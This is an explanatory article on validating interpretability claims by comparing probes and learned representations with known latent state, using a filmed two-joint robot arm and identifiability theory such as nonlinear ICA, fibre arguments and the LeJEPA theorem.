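# Checking learned representations against known latent state to validate interpretability claims

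## What is compared with what: latent state, representation and probe

Interpretability research studies what trained neural networks compute internally. A network turns an input into an output through many intermediate numbers, called activations, and much of the field is about working out what those numbers represent. A common method is to train a small separate predictor, called a probe, to predict some quantity from the activations, such as the tense of a sentence or the position of a piece on a game board. When the probe succeeds, researchers often conclude that the network represents that quantity. For most networks in practical use, they cannot check this conclusion much further because nobody has a full record of the circumstances that produced the inputs. In a game, a simulator or a synthetic dataset, the experimenter can read the true state exactly and compare it with the activations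 to check whether the conclusion was right.

### A two-joint arm in front of a camera

In a simple example, a fixed camera films a robot arm with a shoulder joint and an elbow joint. The two joint angles are the latent state z, the variables that generate the image. The network receives only the image, which is the observation x. The mixing function g maps the angles to the image, so x = g(z). The name fits because the pixels that show the forearm depend on both angles. The encoder f is the part of the network that turns the image into activations, and its output f(x) is the representation. The composed map h(z) = f(g(z)) maps the true angles to the activations. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) is the source of this notation and reports training networks on simulated images of such an arm.

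Calling the angles "the" latent state is a choice of description. The position of the hand follows from the two angles, and someone could describe the arm by the hand's position instead. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus et al., 2026) makes the same point with an electrical circuit. Two physical laws relate its temperature, resistance, current and voltage, so only two of these quantities can vary freely, and a list of two describes the circuit as correctly as a list of four. Similarly, a network whose activations track the hand represents the arm correctly in other terms, though slightly incompletely, since the arm can reach most points with the elbow bent either way.

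### Training and scoring a probe

To probe for the shoulder angle, an experimenter freezes the network's weights, runs thousands of images through the network, and stores each set of activations with the true angle. A linear probe predicts the angle as a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant. The experimenter uses regression to find the probe's weights that minimize squared error on one part of the data, then scores the probe on the rest. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method, stresses that this score depends on the network, the probe and the dataset together, so using another probe or other images can change it even when the network stays the same.

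For a continuous quantity such as an angle the usual score is R²:

R² = 1 − Σ(predicted − true)² / Σ(mean − true)²

The upper sum adds the probe's squared errors, and the lower sum adds the squared errors from always guessing the average angle. A perfect probe scores 1 and the constant guess scores 0. R² has no lower limit, because a predictor can do worse than the constant guess (Chicco, Warrens and Jurman, 2021, *The coefficient of determination R-squared is more informative than SMAPE*). Suppose the shoulder angles have a standard deviation of 30 degrees and the probe's typical (root-mean-square) error is 6 degrees. Then R² is 1 − 36/900, or 0.96. On footage where the standard deviation is only 10 degrees, the same errors give 0.64.

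Probing involves only observation, whereas an intervention deliberately changes something to see what follows. With the arm, the experimenter can change the latent state by turning the elbow ten degrees, leaving the shoulder alone, and taking a new picture. The experimenter can also change an activation by overwriting some of the numbers partway through the computation and letting the rest of the network run from there.

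### Four claims about an angle

"The network represents the elbow angle" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one may not support another.

The weakest claim is that the elbow angle is decodable, meaning that a probe can predict it on held-out data from the same distribution. Suppose that all the footage comes from one controller, which bends the elbow whenever it raises the shoulder, so that the two angles correlate at 0.95, and that the activations vary only with the shoulder angle. A linear probe for the elbow angle will still reach an R² of about 0.90, the square of the correlation, on new footage from that controller. If the experimenter then moves the two joints independently, keeping the spread of each angle the same, the probe's R² falls to about −0.9. The elbow angle was decodable but not encoded. A variable is encoded if the representation varies with it and continues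 to do so once the variable is separated from its correlates. Probes can also mislead for reasons other than correlated variables.

A network may encode an angle without using it. A variable counts as used when changing the part of the representation that carries it changes the output accordingly. For example, a network trained to output the height of the elbow joint above the table needs only the shoulder angle. The image also shows the forearm, so some activations may follow the elbow angle even if the output layer gives them a weight of zero. Overwriting those activations doesn't change the output, so the elbow angle is encoded but not used. Something similar happens in language models. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) found that sentence representations can encode linguistic properties that the main task does not need. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel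 and colleagues, 2020) tested whether a property is used by removing it from the representation and measuring how much performance on the main task fell. As Belinkov summarises the results, properties that probes read easily could often be removed without much loss in performance.

A network can also use both angles without giving either its own coordinate, meaning a single activation that follows only that angle. For example, one activation might equal 0.8 times the shoulder angle plus 0.6 times the elbow angle, and another might equal −0.6 times the shoulder angle plus 0.8 times the elbow angle. The next layer or a linear probe can then recover the shoulder angle exactly by subtracting 0.6 times the second activation from 0.8 times the first. To raise the shoulder angle by ten degrees inside the network without changing the elbow angle, an experimenter has to add 8 to the first activation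 and subtract 6 from the second, because changing only one activation would change both angles. *Compact but Moving* (2026), a study of interventions in recurrent networks, cites a line of work in which the variables that matter for behaviour may also be spread across whole subspaces. Conversely, an angle can have its own coordinate that the network does not use, as would happen if the zero-weight activation in the last paragraph followed only the elbow angle.

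### Identifiability and equivalence classes

A second network trained on the same footage with the same objective can perform exactly as well as the first even if its activations are a rotated version of the first network's, with the two angles mixed in different proportions. Identifiability theory, a branch of statistics, studies which properties of a representation the data and objective determine and which they do not.

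Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, explain identifiability with a simulated coin. A computer draws a number from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and records heads if the number is above zero. The chance of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ. A mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 2 gives heads 69 per cent of the time, and so does a mean of 10 with a standard deviation of 20. With enough tosses we can estimate the ratio, but we can never determine which of these pairs produced them. All pairs with the same ratio form an equivalence class, and the parameters are identifiable up to that class.

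For representations, the equivalence class is a set of changes that the theory allows. In the definition that Joshi, Saulus and colleagues use, an encoder identifies the latent state up to a class of maps if the composed map h belongs to the class. A theorem about a training objective is stronger because it establishes this for every encoder that is optimal under the objective. No useful theorem of this kind is available for a nonlinear mixing function without further assumptions. When assumptions permit one, the class is usually one of these three, shown for a shoulder angle a and an elbow angle b.

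| Allowed change | Two activations that would qualify | Fitting score |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering and rescaling | −2b and 0.5a | mean correlation coefficient (MCC) |
| Reordering, with a smooth invertible curve applied to each variable | sinh b and tanh a | MCC computed on ranks |
| Any invertible linear mix, plus a constant | 0.8a + 0.6b and −0.6a + 0.8b + 3 | R² of a linear probe |

The kind of recovery in the top two rows is called component-wise identifiability, and the kind in the bottom row is called linear identifiability. MCC pairs each latent variable with one activation and averages the correlations. For the mixed pair in the bottom row, MCC is 0.8 if the angles are independent and have equal spread, while a linear probe has an R² of 1. The scores differ because MCC penalises mixing, whereas R² measures only whether the angles are linearly recoverable. A third common score, DCI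 disentanglement, is based on how a trained predictor spreads its reliance over the activations, and it equals 1 when each activation matters for at most one variable. It does not require equal numbers of activations and latent variables, which is useful because real networks have far more activations than an arm has joints.

### What changes when the latent state is known

An experimenter with the arm can step its joints through a grid of poses, photograph each one, and record the network's activations. This gives the value of h, the map from joint angles to activations, at each pose, so the experimenter can measure whether this network recovered the angles. Someone with only the images must rely on a theorem to argue that the activations match the joint angles.

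Theory has three other uses. First, it specifies which transformation may remain between the latent state and the learned representation. If the theorem guarantees recovery up to a rotation, for example, mixed coordinates are not a sign of failure. Second, knowing this transformation determines which score is appropriate. Third, theory gives grounds for expecting the result to hold for another network, another training run, or a system whose state nobody can read. A measurement on one arm gives no such grounds, because it does not show which features of the set-up produced the success.

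The experiment by Klindt and colleagues shows how much recovery of the latent state can depend on one such feature. Their method, LeJEPA, trains an encoder without labels by pulling together the representations of related images while keeping the full set of representations in a round Gaussian cloud. Their theorem guarantees recovery of the latent state up to a rotation or reflection if the latent state is Gaussian. When they drew the joint angles from a Gaussian, with successive poses closely correlated, a linear map between activations and angles reached an R² of 0.95. When they took the poses from recordings of a controller at work, with the same rendering and objective, the overall R² never exceeded 0.5.

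That overall figure measures how well the angles linearly predict the activations, whereas a probe predicts the angles from the activations. Only someone who knows z can compute the overall figure. In the best controller run, ordinary linear probes recovered the two angles with R² values of 0.80 and 0.78, which many researchers would report as a success. But a linear function of the true angles explained only half of the variance in the activations, so the representation was far from a rotated copy of the angles.

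### Association, intervention, counterfactual

The study of causation has a standard way to distinguish observing from changing. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) sorts questions into three levels, often pictured as a ladder. Association concerns what we can learn about one thing by observing another. Intervention concerns what happens if someone acts, and Pearl writes do(x) for setting a variable to x, as distinct from observing x. A counterfactual concerns what would have happened in a particular case, given what did happen. Answering a question at any level requires information from that level or a higher one. For example, sales records alone do not show what doubling the price would do.

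In the arm example, a probe's R² measures an association. Turning only the elbow, or overwriting an activation, is an intervention. A counterfactual question concerns a single frame. If the network's estimate of the hand's position was wrong in that frame, would it have been right had the activations carried the true elbow angle? Pearl argues that experiments cannot answer such questions because nobody can rerun a trial on a patient who has already taken the drug. Researchers can come much closer to such a rerun with a frozen network and a stored image, or with a simulator reset to the same state and random numbers, but they still have to decide what to hold fixed.

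Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, apply the causal ladder to interpretability. By their account, a successful probe supports the claim that a concept can be decoded from a layer, and a successful intervention supports the claim that changing the layer changes behaviour under the conditions tested. Neither shows that the experimenter has found the one mechanism responsible. In a pilot study, they compared 186 claims from 50 papers with the methods behind them and found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence. The count depends on how they assigned verbs such as "encodes" to levels of the ladder, and they attribute the mismatch to unsettled vocabulary rather than bad findings. Some studies already combine probing with intervention. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (2026) trained probes on two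 learned simulators of the video games Breakout and Pong, where the game state is known, and then intervened on the same representations to check that the simulators use them.

### When a network has a world model

The term "world model" has no settled definition. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) proposes testable criteria. Its setup consists of a world, an observation of it, and a network split in two at some layer. The layer contains a world model if a simple map from its activations gives the same result as a simple description of the world. For the arm, the description is the pair of joint angles and the map is a linear probe. The description and the map must both come from classes fixed in advance, because a sufficiently complicated probe could extract the angles from almost any layer that preserves the information about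 them. The definition does not require the network to simulate actions. Good behaviour is not enough to satisfy it, since a lookup table could play perfect tic-tac-toe.

This alone admits trivial cases, so two further conditions exclude them. One is that the model must be learned, meaning that no equally simple map gets the angles from the input. To check this, the experimenter has to fit the same kind of probe to the raw pixels. In synthetic tests by Klindt and colleagues, a linear map from the raw observations already reached an R² of 0.73 to 0.78, while one from the trained encoder exceeded 0.999 in all but the largest test. Time series pose a subtler problem because, by a theorem of Floris Takens, 2n + 1 successive readings from one sensor generally contain a smoothly deformed copy of an n-dimensional system's entire state. The moving arm has four dimensions, two angles and two speeds,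 so nine readings could be enough to contain its state before any network processes them.

The model must also be emergent, meaning that no equally simple map recovers the angles from the output. A network trained to report joint angles will obviously hold them just before it reports them. A network trained to predict the next video frame meets this condition only if a linear probe recovers the angles less accurately from the predicted frame than from the activations.

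A network could meet both conditions without using the angles, so Li and colleagues define a causal world model, in which the modelled state determines some aspect of the output. If an experimenter overwrites the encoded shoulder angle, the predicted frame should show the arm in the corresponding position. In a causally complete model, the modelled state determines the whole output. A model of only the two angles could not be complete for a moving arm, because the next frame also depends on the speeds.

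The definition must hold for every state of the world under study. Because the joints are correlated in the controller's footage, a probe that predicts the elbow from the shoulder satisfies the definition there, but it fails once the joints move independently. Li and colleagues call a model "local" if it holds for only some states, and they suspect that general-purpose systems will contain only local models. They also expect the equations to hold only approximately, since a network may combine a world model with rules of thumb. They leave the required closeness of the approximation to context, noting that earlier work has claimed world models based on probes that were well above chance but far from accurate.

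## Why data and task performance do not determine a representation

Without access to the latent state, we cannot determine what a network represents from its training data or its task performance. Many different sets of latent variables could have generated exactly the same data, and many different representations can produce exactly the same outputs. Collecting more data or reaching a higher score would not solve either problem.

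### Latent variables that the data cannot tell apart

The ambiguity already appears in factor analysis, a classical statistical method that treats each observation as a weighted sum of a few hidden factors plus noise, x = Bz + ε. Moran and Aragam (2026), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning*, explain that when the factors are independent standard Gaussian variables, the data cannot distinguish them from rotated versions of themselves. For any rotation matrix P, the rotated factors Pᵀz are also independent standard Gaussian variables, and changing the weights to BP leaves every observation the same, because Bz = (BP)(Pᵀz). All the rotated versions therefore have the same likelihood, however much data is available.

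Linear mixtures can be separated if we assume that the latent variables are independent and not Gaussian. For example, two independent uniform variables fill a square. If the square is rotated by 45 degrees, the coordinates are no longer independent, because a point near the left or right corner must be near the middle height. Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for the orientation that makes the coordinates independent, and this recovers the latent variables up to order and scale.

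This doesn't work for nonlinear mixtures. In *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999) showed that there are always infinitely many solutions if the mixing function is unrestricted. They also showed how to construct these solutions. Their method slightly generalises one that, according to Hyvärinen and colleagues, Darmois published in 1952.

Percentiles are enough to turn the same data into independent components in more than one way. Suppose the observations are people's heights and weights. Each height can be replaced by its percentile in the population, and each weight by its percentile among people of that height. The first number is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The second is too, at every height, so the two numbers are independent. No information is lost, because the percentile tables can be used to convert the pair back into a height and a weight. An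 algorithm looking for independent components would therefore have to accept this pair as a perfect answer. But starting with each person's weight percentile, and then taking their height percentile among people of the same weight, gives a second pair of independent numbers. Adjusting each number separately cannot turn the first pair into the second. With more than two measurements, each new percentile is taken among cases that match on all the earlier measurements. The textbook *Independent Component Analysis* (Hyvärinen, Karhunen and Oja, 2001) adds that applying any linear transformation to the data beforehand generally gives yet another solution.

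Knowing the distributions of the true latent variables would not help identify them, since the percentiles of a false solution's variables can be converted to match those distributions exactly.

The textbook also reports Lin's counting argument for why the linear case is much easier. A smooth mixing function is approximately linear near any single point, where independence gives half as many equations as there are unknown mixing weights, leaving scale aside. A linear mixture has the same weights everywhere, so equations from a second point can provide the missing half. In a nonlinear mixture, the weights change from point to point, so each new point adds unknowns as well as equations.

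### A rotation that depends on distance

A two-dimensional example shows how badly a false solution can scramble the true variables. Let z₁ and z₂ be independent standard Gaussian variables, and let r be the distance of the point (z₁, z₂) from the origin. Rotate each point about the origin by the angle θ = (π/2)r²:

w₁ = z₁ cos θ − z₂ sin θ

w₂ = z₁ sin θ + z₂ cos θ

Points at distance 1 from the origin make a quarter turn, points at distance √2 a half turn, and points at distance 2 a full turn. When z₂ is 0 and z₁ is 1, 1.41, 1.73 and 2, w₁ is 0, −1.41, 0 and 2, and w₂ is 1, 0, −1.73 and 0. Each new coordinate is a nonlinear function of both old ones.

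The distribution nevertheless stays exactly the same. We can cut the Gaussian cloud into thin rings around the origin. The density is constant around each ring, so turning the rings does not change it, even if neighbouring rings turn by different amounts. The new coordinates w₁ and w₂ are therefore independent standard Gaussian variables, as z₁ and z₂ were.

Now suppose z₁ and z₂ are the two joint angles of the filmed robot arm, rescaled to be standard Gaussian. The camera turns them into images through the mixing function g. Another function, which first undoes the twist and then applies g, turns w₁ and w₂ into the same images with the same frequencies. The images are therefore equally compatible with z or w as the latent state, so they cannot show whether an encoder that outputs w has recovered the latent state or scrambled it.

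An experimenter with access to the true angles would notice the twist at once. A linear probe for z₁ on the twisted coordinates has an R² of 1/(1 + π²)², or about 0.008, whereas it would have been 1 after a rotation by a fixed angle. Yet w still contains all the information about the angles. The twist does not change a point's distance from the origin, so a sufficiently flexible probe could calculate θ from that distance and rotate the point back.

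This also happens with non-Gaussian variables. If points are spread uniformly over a square, we can rotate the points inside a circle around the circle's centre, by an angle that shrinks to zero at the edge, without changing the density anywhere. *Causal Component Analysis* (2023) constructs a distribution-preserving map for two variables whose density is flat in the middle with Gaussian-shaped tails. *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem* (2019) points out that applying such a map to the output of any nonlinear ICA solution gives another solution, so one solution yields infinitely many.

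All these constructions treat the observations as separate draws, in no particular order. Extra structure, such as the order of video frames, can rule out the false solutions. In several theorems, such structure makes the latent state recoverable again.

### The 2018 impossibility theorem and its training study

For some years these results had little influence on deep learning research into "disentangled" representations, in which changing one underlying factor of an image, such as an object's colour, changes only one coordinate. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) stated the problem in that field's terms in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. Their theorem states that, for any two or more independent latent variables with a probability density, infinitely many invertible maps leave the joint distribution unchanged while making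 every new coordinate depend on every old one almost everywhere. A representation that is disentangled with respect to the original variables is then entangled with respect to the new ones, and observations alone cannot determine which set is the real one.

They also ran a training study to accompany the theorem. It is now mainly of historical interest because it used small image networks called variational autoencoders. These networks compress each image into a few noisy numbers, ten in this study, and then reconstruct the image from them. The team trained more than 12,000 models, covering six methods, seven datasets, and six strengths of each method's disentangling penalty. They repeated every combination with 50 random seeds, which determine a run's starting weights and other chance events.

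On average, the choice of method explained only 37 per cent of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59 per cent, and the random seed accounted for the rest. In many cases, a run with a poor setting outscored a run with a good one because of the seed. Quantities that need no labels, such as image reconstruction error, did not reliably identify the good runs. Settings that had scored best in one run did at least as well as a randomly chosen model 80.7 per cent of the time when only the seed changed. When the dataset and score were both different, the figure was 54.9 per cent, little better than chance.

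The experiment shows that the architecture, optimiser and objective used in these models did not reliably lead to the true factors. The theorem needs no experimental confirmation, and the study does not provide it, because training runs can also differ when some of them stop at poor solutions. This could happen even if the best solution were unique. The researchers could discover that the models did not reliably find the true factors only because their datasets included those factors. All six disentanglement scores require them, or a large supply of labels derived from them.

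### Representations that the outputs cannot tell apart

The second argument would hold even if everyone agreed on the latent variables. It concerns inferences about networks trained to produce a particular output, such as "the network answers correctly, so it must represent this variable" or "the task doesn't require this variable, so the network must have discarded it".

*A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (Sevetlidis, 2026) divides such a network into an encoder f, which produces the representation, and a head c, which turns the representation into an output. Together they compute the predictor, c(f(x)). The training loss depends only on the predictor, and many pairs of encoder and head can compute the same predictor. A fibre is the set of all permitted pairs that do so.

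A property of the representation is identifiable from the predictor if and only if either all pairs in the fibre have it or none do. If two pairs compute the same predictor and only one has the property, we cannot tell from the predictor whether a given network has it. Otherwise, the predictor determines whether the network has it.

In the arm example, the height of the elbow joint depends only on the shoulder angle. A network that reports this height from an image could have an encoder that outputs only the shoulder angle, or one that outputs both angles and a head that ignores the elbow angle. Both versions give the same answer on every image, so we cannot determine from the answers whether the representation encodes the elbow angle. We can still infer that the representation contains enough information to compute the height, because any encoder in the fibre must pass that much to its head.

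The same trick works on any network. Take any quantity q(x), append it to the representation, and have the head ignore it:

new encoder: f′(x) = (f(x), q(x))

new head: c′(u, v) = c(u)

Then c′(f′(x)) = c(f(x)) for every input, so every prediction stays the same, as do accuracy and loss. But the representation may have become less compressed, sensitive to a change in lighting that did not affect it before, or informative about something irrelevant to the task. None of these properties can be identified from behaviour if the permitted networks include ones with ignored coordinates.

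Sevetlidis demonstrates this with a network that classifies whether the person in a photograph is smiling, with 93 per cent test accuracy. The photographs also have 39 other labels, such as whether the person is wearing a hat. Appending any one of these labels to the network's representation let a linear probe read that label perfectly and changed none of the network's predictions. The probe's score, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, rose by an average of 0.137. The gain is modest because many of the labels were already easy to read from the original network, which had never been trained on them. For hats, the score was 0.975 before the label was appended.

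Perfect probe scores are guaranteed here, as Sevetlidis acknowledges, because the experimenter put the answer into the representation. The labels also came from the dataset's annotations, so strictly speaking the enlarged network receives more than the photograph. The example proves that the fibre contains very different representations, but it doesn't show whether ordinary training would produce them.

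### Different training methods on the Waterbirds photographs

Sevetlidis's other main experiment uses networks that nobody altered by hand. In the Waterbirds dataset, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the background, water or land, is a distraction. Sevetlidis started every network from the same pretrained image model and trained ten with each of several methods. One was ordinary training on the labels. Two others restricted the representation, one with a bottleneck and the other by penalising the information it retained about the image (a "variational" bottleneck). An augmentation penalty penalised changes in the representation when the image was altered, and a contrastive objective trained the network to represent images with the same label similarly. For each constrained method, Sevetlidis picked the version whose validation accuracy and loss were closest to those of ordinary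 training.

| Training method | Test accuracy (%) | Accuracy on worst group (%) | Background probe (%) | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.7 | 59.0 | 88.7 | 35.7 |
| Bottleneck | 88.3 | 55.2 | 82.1 | 1.9 |
| Variational bottleneck | 88.8 | 54.5 | 85.5 | 1.8 |
| Augmentation penalty | 89.0 | 63.1 | 89.3 | 20.8 |
| Contrastive | 88.8 | 60.0 | 89.3 | 18.7 |

The background probe is a linear probe that predicts water or land from the frozen representation, and guessing would score 50%. Effective rank is roughly the number of directions over which the activations spread. It ranges from about 2 to about 36 across methods, while test accuracy varies by little more than a percentage point. You therefore can't tell from accuracy alone which kind of representation a method has learned.

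The probe results vary much less. A probe could read the background 82 per cent of the time even from the bottleneck networks, whose activations were confined to about two directions. Another method trained the network adversarially to remove the background. It reduced the effective rank by 32 but lowered the probe's score by only 0.37 percentage points. The stated aim of a training objective is therefore not good evidence of what the representation contains either.

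These networks do not belong to a single fibre. Their overall accuracy is similar, but accuracy on the worst group (the combination of bird and background that a network handles least well) ranges from 54.5 to 63.1 per cent, so they must make different mistakes. Sevetlidis also looked for trained networks that agreed on individual predictions. In six pairs that the paper lists, the two networks disagreed on between 2 and 5 per cent of images. Their representations were fairly alike, scoring 0.86 to 0.92 on a similarity index where 1 means identical up to rotation and scale, and probe scores differed by less than 0.03 within each pair. Six selected pairs are weak evidence, but they suggest that trained networks with nearly the same behaviour may differ far less than the theory permits.

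### How much training narrows the possibilities

The main reply to both arguments is that training does not choose at random among all the solutions that fit. A network that reproduced the arm's images from the twisted coordinates would have to learn the spiral as well as the camera's geometry, so the untwisted version may well be easier to learn. Locatello and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem covers arbitrary data, and that real data may have structure a suitable method can exploit. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that some models may naturally converge on the true factors.

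One way to make the reply precise is to restrict the mixing function. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) limits how the latent variables' separate effects on the observation may overlap. It proves that, under suitable assumptions, a large class of false solutions violates this restriction, including those built from percentiles and those built from certain distribution-preserving maps that use a fixed-angle rotation. It does not prove that the restriction rules out all other false solutions.

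Architecture can narrow a fibre in the same way. Suppose the head is injective, meaning that it never gives the same output for two different representations. If mirroring an image doesn't change the network's output, then it doesn't change the representation either. But an injective head also means that everything in the representation could in principle be worked out from the output, which excludes most of what interpretability researchers hope to find. For example, a classifier that outputs only "waterbird" or "landbird" could have at most two distinct representations.

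The training objective helps determine the representation only if it depends on the representation itself, as a penalty on its size or information content does. A loss computed from the outputs alone has the same value for every representation in the fibre. Optimisation selects one of these representations but does not rule out the others. Sevetlidis notes that a deterministic selection rule makes any property of the representation well defined, but as a property of the predictor and the rule together. A claim about such a property is therefore about what a given training procedure produces, and may no longer hold if the procedure changes.

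Listing these influences does not show that they narrow the solutions enough. A proof would have to specify which transformations of the latent state are acceptable and show that every optimum of the objective is one of them. It would also have to cover nearly optimal solutions, because training never reaches the exact optimum. For Gaussian latent variables, Klindt and colleagues prove one theorem about exact optima and another that bounds the error of nearly optimal solutions. Applying these theorems still requires checking that training gets close to the optimum and that the world satisfies their assumptions.

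Without a proof, the evidence has to come from many trained networks. Agreement among them isn't enough, because a hundred networks with the same bias could all settle on the same wrong coordinates. Sevetlidis cites a distinction by Nelson and colleagues between statistical identifiability, where separate runs arrive at consistent representations, and structural identifiability, where the representations match the true factors. In a known-state environment, an experimenter can compare each network's representation with the latent state and vary the seed, architecture and data to see when the match fails. A harder test would be to continue training a network with its outputs held fixed while pushing its representation away from the true variables. If the representation moved easily, the original match had depended on where training happened to stop.

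Such experiments can show how a training procedure behaves in the worlds where someone has tried it. Locatello and colleagues conclude that learning the true factors requires assumptions about both the model and the data. The model must favour a particular set of solutions, and the data must be such that those solutions are the true ones. An engineer can build the first assumption into a network, but the second concerns how the observations were generated, and the twisted Gaussian shows that the observations alone may not be enough to confirm it.

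## Assumptions that let a learner recover the latent state

The false solutions in the last section applied to data drawn independently from one fixed distribution. Most data has more structure. Video frames are ordered, a robot's log records the command that preceded each frame, and an experimenter can photograph an arm before and after moving only one joint. A false solution must reproduce this structure too. With enough structure, the learned state can differ from the true latent state only by simple changes, which a theorem can specify.

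These theorems also require the observation to determine the latent state, since no encoder can recover an angle that doesn't affect the camera image. They differ in which transformations of the latent state they leave undetermined, so they predict different probe results.

| Extra structure | What the theorem leaves open | Score that should reach 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian means and variances that change with a recorded label | Order, scale and offset of each variable | MCC |
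| Gaussian variances that change over time | Any invertible linear mix of the squared variables | R² of a linear probe for the squares |
| Pairs of observations that share some variables | Any invertible function of the shared variables together | R² of a nonlinear probe |
| Gaussian variables that drift at the same rate | Rotation or reflection | R² of a linear probe |
| The same, with each variable affecting a different set of observed quantities | Order and sign | MCC |
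| Actions that alter the variables' motion in enough different ways | Order, and an invertible curve for each variable | MCC on ranks |

### Distributions that change with a label or over time

Suppose the arm works in several regimes, such as sorting, stacking and idling, and a log records the regime for each frame. Within a regime the two joint angles are independent, but their distributions differ between regimes. A false solution would have to make its coordinates independent in every regime. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, prove that no false solution can do this when there are enough regimes. The regime is an example of what they call an auxiliary variable, u, which could also be a class label or a time index.

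The number of regimes needed depends on how the distributions can change. In the theorem, the log density of each latent variable is a weighted sum of k fixed functions, with weights set by the regime, plus terms that don't affect this number. For a Gaussian variable whose mean and variance both change, k is 2 and the functions are z and z². With n latent variables, the data must include nk + 1 regimes, and the differences between the first regime's weights and those of the others must be linearly independent. The two-joint arm has n = 2 and k = 2, so it needs five regimes that meet this condition.

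A model of this kind that matches the distribution of images in every regime recovers z and z² for each joint up to a linear map. Under mild smoothness conditions, this map does not mix the joints. If the learned model is also Gaussian, the true z and z² must each be a combination of the learned variable and its square. A squared term in z would produce a fourth power in z², so z must be a linear function of the learned variable, and MCC should reach 1. In simulations with five latent variables and 40 regimes, the identifiable variational autoencoder scored above 0.95. An ordinary variational autoencoder and two variants designed for disentanglement did not recover the variables.

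If only the means of Gaussian variables change, and their variances are equal, a learner may recover a rotated version of the variables. The data in each regime form a round cloud, and a rotation moves the clouds but keeps them round, so adding regimes does not rule it out. A linear probe should still score 1, but MCC may be lower. Khemakhem and colleagues originally claimed that their theorem also covered discrete observations, such as text, but withdrew the claim after finding an error in the proof.

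Hyvärinen and Morioka (2016), in *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA*, had already shown that the labels can come from time alone. Their method cuts a recording into segments and trains a network to tell which segment each data point came from. A network that does this perfectly must encode the differences between the segments' log densities in its last hidden layer. The mixing function stretches the data in the same way in every segment, so the stretching cancels in these differences, leaving a weighted sum of functions of the individual latent variables, with different weights in each segment. If the weights vary independently enough, the last hidden layer is an invertible linear mix of those functions.

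For Gaussian variables with mean zero and changing variance, the functions are squares. A linear probe for the square has an R² of 1, but a linear probe for the variable itself has an R² of 0, because a symmetric variable with mean zero is uncorrelated with its square. An experimenter who probed only for the variable itself would wrongly conclude that the network had learned nothing about it. Linear ICA on the hidden layer can separate the squares. The signs can also be recovered in principle, though Hyvärinen and Morioka warn that the procedure in their proof may be very difficult to carry out.

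The theorem covers only variables whose distributions change between segments, since the others do not help the classifier. It also assumes a perfect classifier, and good accuracy does not show that a network is close to one. Khemakhem and colleagues built a dataset in which one observed quantity was nearly enough to identify the segment. Networks trained with the time-contrastive method classified the segments accurately but did not recover the latent variables. The identifiable autoencoder avoided this shortcut because it has to model the whole distribution of the data.

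### Time order, paired samples and interventions

A recording whose distribution never changes can also help a learner recover the latent state. In permutation-contrastive learning, a network learns to distinguish real pairs of neighbouring time points from pairs in which one point comes from a random time. According to the summary in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (2018), this recovers independent components even if they all have the same distribution, provided that their dependence on the past is "non-Gaussian enough". MCC on ranks is a suitable score because each recovered component may be a nonlinear, monotonic function of the true one.

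In causal representation learning, the latent variables may also influence one another, and the extra structure needed to recover them often comes from interventions. *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle* (Yao, Rancati and colleagues, 2024) shows that 30 existing results in and near this field are cases of one argument. In each, some property of part of the latent state stays the same across a group of observations. For paired samples, this property is the values of some variables. For interventions, it is often their distribution, and for time series, it is the probability of their next values given the current state.

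For example, an experimenter photographs the arm, turns the shoulder by an unrecorded amount, and photographs it again. The elbow angle is the same in both pictures. If training forces one part of the representation to be equal across each pair, and the whole representation to keep all the information in the image, then the shared part must encode the elbow angle and nothing else. The experimenter has to know which photographs belong together and how many variables they share. The shoulder angle must also vary enough that no function of it stays the same across the pairs, because the shared part could then encode that function too.

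The guarantee here is block-identifiability, which means that the representation separates the shared variables from the rest but may mix the shared variables with each other. If a pair shared two variables, the block could encode them in the twisted coordinates of the last section, which a linear probe can barely decode. The test for this guarantee is therefore a flexible nonlinear probe for the shared variables. A second probe should check that the block predicts the shoulder no better than the elbow angle alone does. If each block contains only one variable, recovery is component-wise.

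Yao and colleagues also find that any change that leaves the right part of the distribution intact is enough to recover the variables, even if it is not a causal intervention. Causal assumptions are needed to also work out which latent variables influence which.

### The LeJEPA theorem

The theorem by Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, which guaranteed recovery of the arm's angles up to a rotation, is simple enough to follow from start to finish. It assumes a "Gaussian world", in which N independent latent variables have standard Gaussian distributions and drift from one observation to the next:

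z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η

Here η is fresh standard Gaussian noise and ρ, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between successive values. The factor √(1 − ρ²) keeps the variance at 1. LeJEPA receives only the observations g(z) and g(z′). It is trained to minimise the average squared distance between their representations, E‖h(z′) − h(z)‖², while keeping the representation's distribution standard Gaussian. The theorem also sets the number of output coordinates to N.

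Since every coordinate hᵢ of the representation has variance 1, expanding the square gives

E‖h(z′) − h(z)‖² = 2N − 2 Σᵢ E[hᵢ(z′) hᵢ(z)]

Minimising the distance therefore maximises the correlation between each coordinate's current value and its value at the next observation. The remaining step is to find which functions of z maximise this correlation.

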